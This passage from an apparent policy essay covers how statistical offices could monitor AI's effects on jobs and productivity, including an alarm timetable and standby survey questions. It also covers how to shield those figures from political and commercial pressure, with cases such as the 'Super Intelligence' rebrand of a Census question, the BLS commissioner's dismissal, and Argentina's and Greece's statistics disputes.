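| Contradictory | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

In both months, the lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence. The last column is derived from the percentiles. If the 12 indicators were independent and the economy had not changed, six or more would score mild or strong only about one time in fifty, so the July readings look more unusual than the lab's conclusion suggests.

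The main reason for the high count is probably the baseline. The lab centres each normal range on the indicator's trend value in 2010 and does not extend the trend, so an indicator that was already rising in 2010 and continued to rise on the same trend will eventually score as strong evidence. Both of the strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets, come from long upward trends that began before generative AI. The lab chose this baseline deliberately because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. This is defensible for judging whether the economy is moving towards one that runs mostly on capital, but it does little to show whether AI has changed anything. Several indicators also overlap, so they are far from independent.

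The three direct measures of growth (output, output per hour and total factor productivity) were all neutral in July. The only rating that changed after the launch was for real interest rates, which went from neutral to mild, and government borrowing or central bank policy could have caused that change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab described interest rates the same way in June and July, as elevated but not decisively outside the historical range. Publishing the percentile would show readers whether an indicator had moved sharply or only just crossed a threshold.

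The tracker can confirm a transformation but is poorly suited to warn of one. It leaves out leading indicators by design, and a sudden jump takes a full year to show up fully in a one-year average. The lab also doesn't say how many strong ratings would count as decisive. A separate alarm for capital's share of income could be faster. That share was rising by about half a point a year in Nordhaus's data. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030, or nearly four points a year on average. A two-point rise in capital's share within a year would fall between these rates. It would be hard to explain by the old trend and, in the extreme scenario, would occur well before 2030.

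### A timetable with standby questions

An office should measure each indicator about as often as it can change by more than its margin of error, and its response to an alarm should depend on how strong the indicator's evidence is. The thresholds in this timetable are starting points that an office would need to test on past data.

| Indicators | When to read them | What raises the alarm | First response |
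|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability, and AI's share of AI companies' own research | Every three months | Progress at twice the previous year's pace | Prepare the standby questions |
| Firms' use of AI | Every two weeks, as a six-round average | A rise of more than 4 points in 12 weeks | Ask the next panel which tasks and posts have changed |
| Employment of young workers in exposed jobs, relative to other jobs | Monthly, as a three-month average | A fall of 5 per cent from the past year's high | Compare payroll and household data, then survey firms about hiring |
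| Hiring at firms that use AI, from linked wage records | Quarterly | A faster fall than at similar firms, two quarters running | Prepare support for the groups affected |
| Capital's share of income, and productivity | Quarterly | A rise in capital's share of 2 points in a year | Review how taxes on wages pay for public services |
| Time use and wellbeing | Yearly, with a small monthly survey | A change outside the normal range in one group | Question the same people again within three months |

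The rows roughly follow the order in which Soto and colleagues expect changes to appear. The adoption threshold is a little over twice the recent pace of adoption, which is about 1.8 points in 12 weeks. In the payroll study, relative employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell by almost 5 per cent in the eleven months to June 2026, so the third rule would have been about to trigger. That sensitivity seems right for an alarm that first prompts a data check and a short survey.

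How quickly an agency can get results will depend on whether its questions are ready. In February 2025, when the Census Bureau asked for approval to repeat its AI supplement, it was still waiting for clearance to hold the interviews that would test the questions. It published the results on 23 April 2026, 14 months after the request. Substantive changes to the survey also normally need 30 days of public comment. The law allows faster approval in an emergency, but officials might not think a fall in junior hiring qualifies.

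The Bureau could test and get approval for a set of standby questions now, and hold them until an alarm. It might ask firms whether they had left a post unfilled that they would normally have filled, which tasks new staff no longer do, and whether they expected to hire any beginners in the next six months. It might ask graduates how many jobs they had applied for and whether they had taken work outside their field. With the questions already approved, the Bureau could put them to the next panel within two weeks and publish the answers within about a month of the alarm.

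The questions would still need a baseline, so the Bureau could ask them of a twentieth of each panel from the start, or about 10,000 firms a round. At current response rates, that would give at least 6,000 answers over 12 weeks and a margin of error of about one percentage point. After an alarm, the Bureau would ask all firms in the panels.

The response should grow with the evidence. After a first alarm, the statistical office should have to check within a week whether a change in wording, an unusual response rate, a revision or one very large firm caused it. A missed or late reading should trigger the same check. If none of these explains the alarm, the office should ask the standby questions and look for a second, independent source. A minister should have to act, for example by paying for longer job-search help for the workers affected, or explain publicly why not, only if the second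 source confirms the alarm. Sahm could propose automatic payments because the rule had a record covering decades of recessions. An AI alarm will not have such a record for a long time, so only the investigation and the deadline for a decision should be automatic.

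## Protecting the figures from political and commercial pressure

If a minister must act, or explain publicly why not, when a figure crosses a threshold, ministers have a reason to want the figure to stay below it. AI companies also have an interest in the figures, which can affect how investors value the companies and how strictly governments regulate them. Statistical independence means that neither group can decide how the figures turn out.

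### What an office has to control

A government can leave a statistical office's methods alone and still cut a survey that produces unwelcome results, so it helps to distinguish between kinds of independence.

| What the office should control | What a government could do | What guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and wording | Order a change to a question | Rules that leave the decision to the office's head |
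| Release dates | Hold back a bad figure until after an election | A public calendar of release dates |
| Staffing | Dismiss the head, or keep an acting one in the post | Fixed terms and limits on the grounds for dismissal |
| Budget | Cut a survey or leave posts empty | Very little in any country |
| Access to data | Refuse to share tax or benefit records | Laws that let the office demand them |

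The broadest rules are the UN's ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. No court enforces these principles. Under the second, statistical offices should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, and under the fourth they are entitled to comment when somebody misuses their figures.

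European rules are firmer. The European Statistics Code of Practice, adopted in 2005 and backed by an EU regulation, makes the head of each national office solely responsible for methods and for the content and timing of releases. It also bars removing a head on grounds that compromise professional independence.

Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 put the ONS under a new board, the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than a minister. The authority writes a code of practice, checks official statistics against it and can publicly rebuke politicians, as its chair did in 2017 when Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, repeated the claim that leaving the EU would free £350 million a week. But the Act let ministers decide who could see figures before their release, and the ONS did not stop giving early access to its own figures until 2017. A law passed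 that year lets the ONS demand data from public bodies and from all but small companies.

American protections are scattered. Since 1985 a directive from the White House budget office has required agencies to announce in advance when they will release the most important economic indicators. The directive does not cover the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey, so the survey's AI figures lack the strictest protection. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires statistical agencies to be accurate and objective, and their parent departments to support them. But the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) rates the Census Bureau's autonomy "weak", because the law gives most critical decisions to the Commerce Secretary instead of the bureau's director.

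### The "Super Intelligence" question

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He signed it after a White House meeting with technology executives (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). He had run a poll on X whose options included "Super Intelligence" and "Extreme Intelligence" (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption*, 2026). The stated reason for the change was that today's systems amplify human ingenuity instead of merely imitating intelligence.

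For now, the order changes the name but not the meaning. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the law already defines as AI. It applies to reports, websites and other official documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law". It sets no deadline for agencies to switch, but gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a new legal definition (Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026)).

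The Census Bureau switched within three weeks, rewording its business survey from the collection that began on 19 October. It cites the order as the reason. Willison published the old and new questions.

| | Before 19 October 2026 | From 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the business use... | "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" | "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" |
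| Period and scope | Last two weeks, any business function | The same |
| Examples | Machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition | Analysing data; generating marketing material, designs or code; customer service agents; forecasts and prices; quality control by computer vision |

Nearly every item in the new examples has "SI" attached, as in "virtual SI agents". Firms can still answer yes, no or "do not know".

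The share answering yes hardly changed with the new wording. It had been rising by about a third of a point a round, which would have given 24.9 and 25.2 per cent in the first two rounds after the change. Kent Applied's table shows 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, and both shortfalls are small enough to be chance. In health care the share fell from 27.6 to 24.6 per cent when the wording changed, but it had been 24.8 per cent in the round before the 27.6 reading, so that reading was probably unusually high.

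The share of "do not know" answers did rise, from 10 or 11 per cent in late 2025 to 13.9 per cent in the figures that IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported on 3 December. With 20,000 answers, a rise of three points is far too large to be sampling error. It also affects how fast AI seems to be spreading. If the share was 10.5 per cent just before the change, leaving out the firms that answered "do not know" would turn a flat adoption rate into a rise from about 27.5 to 29 per cent.

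Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise, because the examples and the panel of firms also changed. Managers may also have become less sure over the year, as suppliers added AI to software they already used. The name may have affected the share of firms answering yes, even though that share stayed flat. The new examples describe familiar office tasks, which should help people recognise what they use, but a florist who plans her deliveries with a chatbot might sincerely doubt that it is super intelligence. These two effects could be sizeable and cancel out. The name has also become a sign of political loyalty to some people, so some firms may now answer, or decline to answer, according to what they think of the president.

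The Bureau could settle this with a split sample, sending each random quarter of one panel a different version of the question. The four versions would combine each name with each list of examples, and each would get about 5,000 answers. Comparing the two halves that saw different names would measure the name's effect on "do not know" with a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so a single round would clearly show an effect of three points. The Bureau can reasonably argue that the order allows this, because the order yields to law and the law requires accuracy.

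The Bureau can run a weaker test without adding questions. Because firms answer the survey more than once, it can count how many answered yes or no in the summer and "do not know" in the autumn, and compare that with how many made the same switch between earlier rounds. It can also check whether "do not know" became more common on questions that never mentioned AI. If it did, the cause is probably a change in who replied.

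The Bureau openly published the new wording, the date and the reason for the change, so analysts can mark the break. Worryingly, the president altered a survey question for reasons unrelated to measurement, and nothing in American law stopped him. A new legal definition could go further and change which products count, and the adoption rate would then jump or fall even if actual use stayed the same.

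### Dismissal, noise and money

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The Senate had confirmed her 86 to 8 the year before, and JD Vance, now the vice-president, voted for her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data*. Trump said the figures were rigged but "provided no evidence for the charge", according to PBS's *Trump seeks to fire Bureau of Labor Statistics director*.

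A commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could hardly have rigged the jobs figures. The encyclopedia entry *Erika McEntarfer* explains that staff finish the figures before the commissioner sees them and that the commissioner cannot get into the systems that collect the data, so altering a result would take many people, any of whom might complain. Later corrections also went in the same direction as the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. In February 2026, under new leadership, the BLS cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 by more than two-thirds.

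Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, became acting commissioner. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Antoni had told Fox News that the BLS should suspend its monthly jobs report and rely on slower quarterly figures until it had corrected its methods, according to Mediaite's *Just 22,000 Jobs in August*. This would seriously hamper the measurement of AI's effects, because the quarterly records that could show a fall in junior hiring appear months later. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. Wiatrowski was still acting commissioner in January 2026, when Trump named Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist, as his next choice. Commissioners serve four-year terms that often span two administrations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names EJ Antoni to Lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*, but the law lets the president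 end a term early.

There is no sign that anyone has altered a BLS figure since. The more likely harm is that economists who remember August 2025 hesitate to propose questions whose answers could embarrass the White House, and nobody outside the bureau would know about the questions they held back.

In June 2026 the administration issued an order against "statistical noise", the small random changes that the Census Bureau makes to figures so that nobody can work out a particular person's or firm's answer. If a town has two law firms and the Bureau publishes that they employ 41 people between them, either firm can subtract its own staff and learn the size of the other. Publishing 39 or 44 instead prevents this, and these changes mostly cancel out in national totals.

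Federal law still requires the Bureau to protect people's answers, so without noise it would have to withhold more figures or merge them into larger groups. Many data experts think the order makes it hard or even impossible to publish useful figures on local areas and small populations, according to The Census Project's *A Trump push to cut ‘statistical noise’ could mean less data*. The Bureau adds noise to the hiring figures it publishes from wage records, and to the dataset on graduates' earnings that *Graduating into Disruption* uses. If the order covers these products, they could lose detail by place, age and university subject, and AI's first effects on jobs seem most likely to appear in such small groups. The administration has some reason to dislike noise, since local officials and demographers complained that it distorted the 2020 census counts of small places.

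Cutting money and staff is the slowest way to put pressure on a statistical agency, and perhaps the hardest to prove, because governments cut budgets for many reasons. The American Statistical Association estimates that the Census Bureau has lost 15 per cent of its staff since the 2024 fiscal year. The administration's 2026 budget request would have cut the bureau's funding for regular surveys by another 14 per cent in real terms. It also proposed bringing the BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis together in the Commerce Department. For the BLS, the administration proposed an 8 per cent cut and the loss of 150 posts (Particle News' *Trump appoints acting BLS chief as search begins for independent successor*). Cuts at the Census Bureau can also affect other agencies' figures, because it collects data for them, including the household survey behind the unemployment rate.

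The Census Bureau's leadership has also changed. Its director, Robert Santos, resigned in February 2025. Ron Jarmin, a career economist, served as acting director until September, when George Cook, a political appointee in the Commerce Department, took over. A director has a five-year term, and the president must give Congress reasons before removing one, but these protections do little when an acting director fills the post.

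Despite these pressures, the Bureau has so far kept publishing its AI figures every two weeks, except during the 2025 shutdown. In September 2026 it proposed to ask more about AI.

### Argentina and Greece

Argentina is an extreme case of political interference in official statistics. In January 2007 the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistical office. Officials had pressed her for the names of the shops where her staff collected prices, which were secret by law. For years afterwards official inflation stayed around 10 per cent, while most private estimates were above 20 per cent.

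The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries between 2007 and 2011. The prices rose at roughly the official inflation rate in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but nearly three times as fast as the official index in Argentina. Argentina's government fined private economists for publishing higher estimates, so opposition members of Congress began announcing the average of those estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013, and a new government suspended the official index at the end of 2015 and rebuilt it.

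The government had a financial motive to understate inflation because it owed money on bonds linked to the index. If official inflation is 8 per cent a year and actual inflation is 20 per cent, 100 pesos in such bonds grows to 136 after four years, while goods that originally cost 100 pesos cost 207. Paying benefits automatically when a figure crosses a warning threshold would create a similar motive, which is another reason for an alarm to trigger only an investigation.

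In Greece, the pressure came through the courts after the figures were published. Andreas Georgiou left the International Monetary Fund to run the Greek statistical office in August 2010, and that November he raised the estimate of the 2009 budget deficit from 13.6 to 15.4 per cent of GDP. Eurostat had expressed reservations about earlier Greek figures but accepted his without any. Opponents accused him of inflating the deficit to justify austerity, and prosecutors charged him with harming the state. The courts did not definitively clear him of that charge until 2019.

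In 2017 an Athens court convicted Andreas Georgiou, the former head of Greece's statistics office, of the lesser offence of breach of duty and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. He had sent the country's deficit figures to Eurostat without a vote by the office's board. The European code makes the head solely responsible for such decisions, so the court in effect punished him for following it. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece's supreme court had denied him a fair trial by ignoring his request to have the EU's own court interpret the code.

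In both countries, outsiders could tell which figures to believe, but this did not protect the people who produced those figures. Future heads of statistical offices are likely to know this.

### What companies publish about themselves

AI companies publish much of the best evidence on AI's effects, fund some of the outside research, and decide which of their records outsiders can see. A company can mislead readers without falsifying anything by publishing only some of its results. Suppose ten teams inside a company each estimate how its product affects customers' junior hiring. The true effect is zero, but the estimates vary by chance, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the company publishes only the estimates that show hiring going up, the published average will be about 1.6 points above zero.

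Readers can't simply correct for commercial bias, because they don't know its direction. A company that sells AI agents gains from evidence that the agents replace staff when it is selling to finance directors, and from evidence that they don't when it is talking to legislators.

Ramp is a milder case, since it benefits from attention to its index. It says that "46.6% of businesses are using AI", but the figure covers only its own customers. It also says that the official rate "refused to budge" during a period when it tripled from 3 to 9 per cent. Yet its complaint about the old Census question was sound. Commercial critics can improve official figures, provided the statistical office decides how to respond.

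Evidence on how funding affects research findings comes mostly from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies funded by a product's manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Nobody has done a comparable count for research on AI and jobs. Some of the main evidence has funders outside the AI industry. A British research council and two American institutions paid for the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

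Control of the data may matter more than money. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to social scientists left out about half of its American users. A researcher in Italy noticed only because the figures disagreed with a report Facebook had published. Meta later allowed Michael Wagner to observe its joint research with academics on the 2020 US election. In 2023 he judged the studies sound but described the arrangement as "independence by permission". METR's review of Anthropic had the same weakness, since the company removed evidence from it before publication.

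A statistical office that uses company data can require the company to commit to publishing a series before anyone has seen the results, so that the company can't withhold unfavorable ones. It can also insist on running the company's classifier itself on a random sample of records, and on publishing its findings without the company's approval. The BLS has the most reason to set these conditions, since its exposure categories rely partly on company records. An office should also disclose any payment or free software it receives.

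### Who should do the measuring

Outside audit is the least disruptive remedy. In March 2025 the administration ended four advisory committees at the Census Bureau and two at the BLS, which had let outside experts regularly review methods. Restoring them would cost little, since the BLS members were unpaid. A regulator with legal powers, like Britain's, can do more because it can publicly withdraw its approval of a figure. But an audit checks whether an office followed sound methods, and an office can follow them and still fail, as when Britain's Labour Force Survey collapsed because people stopped answering.

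Having several suppliers of data is a stronger defence against tampering. Cavallo's prices exposed Argentina's false figures because they matched official inflation in the neighbouring countries. Measures of AI use, however, differ widely even when nobody is manipulating them, so a gap between the official rate and a private one is not evidence of tampering by itself. An office would first have to publish several series together for a few years to learn how far apart they normally are. A sudden change in the gap would then need an explanation. The Federal Reserve's (2026) comparison of three surveys is a start. It also helps if the suppliers question different people. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expect AI to raise it by 0.5 per cent.

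Researcher access lets outsiders recalculate a figure from the original answers, which makes it the hardest check to evade. But the statistical office, or the department above it, grants that access and could refuse it. A law could require the Census Bureau to admit approved researchers to its AI data within a fixed time after each release.

The most ambitious proposal is a separate observatory for AI, outside both the ministries and the statistical offices. It could hire specialists, work with AI companies and publish findings about a single firm, which confidentiality rules largely prevent a statistical office from doing. But a small new body would be easy to close. It would also have no wage records and no list of firms to sample from, and it would have to persuade people to trust it with their answers. Jarmin's case for the Census Bureau is based on twenty years of linked records, and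 an observatory would need a long time to build anything similar.

Leaving the work to ministries is worse than either. Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* came out in October 2026 as "research and analysis", not official statistics, so the rules for official statistics don't bind it in the same way. It may be a good survey, but the department that runs it is also responsible for helping businesses innovate.

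Dividing the work between two bodies seems best. Statistical offices would collect the data, since they have the records and the legal duty of confidentiality. A small observatory, whose members the legislature appoints for fixed terms, would apply the warning rules to the published figures and announce when a figure crosses its threshold. A government that wanted to suppress a warning would then have to interfere with both bodies, and the observatory would have no figures to alter.

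Some will object that this takes too much power from elected governments. Surveys cost public money and take up people's time, and whether to study AI companions before data centres is a political question. Britain's wellbeing figures exist because a prime minister wanted them, and the White House was within its rights to direct the statistical agencies to study AI's effect on jobs. An independent office that ignored such requests would soon, and deservedly, become irrelevant.

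The government should decide what to measure, and the statistical office should decide how. An instruction concerns methods if it could change a figure when nothing in the world has changed. The government can therefore rename AI in speeches and on websites, but the office should decide what to call it in a questionnaire. Adding noise to data to protect privacy is harder to classify. Congress can properly set in law how much accuracy to give up for privacy, because that is a judgement about values, but statisticians should choose the technique for meeting that standard. A government that disagrees with the office can publish its instruction in writing before the office collects the data, so that everyone who uses the figure knows who asked for the change.
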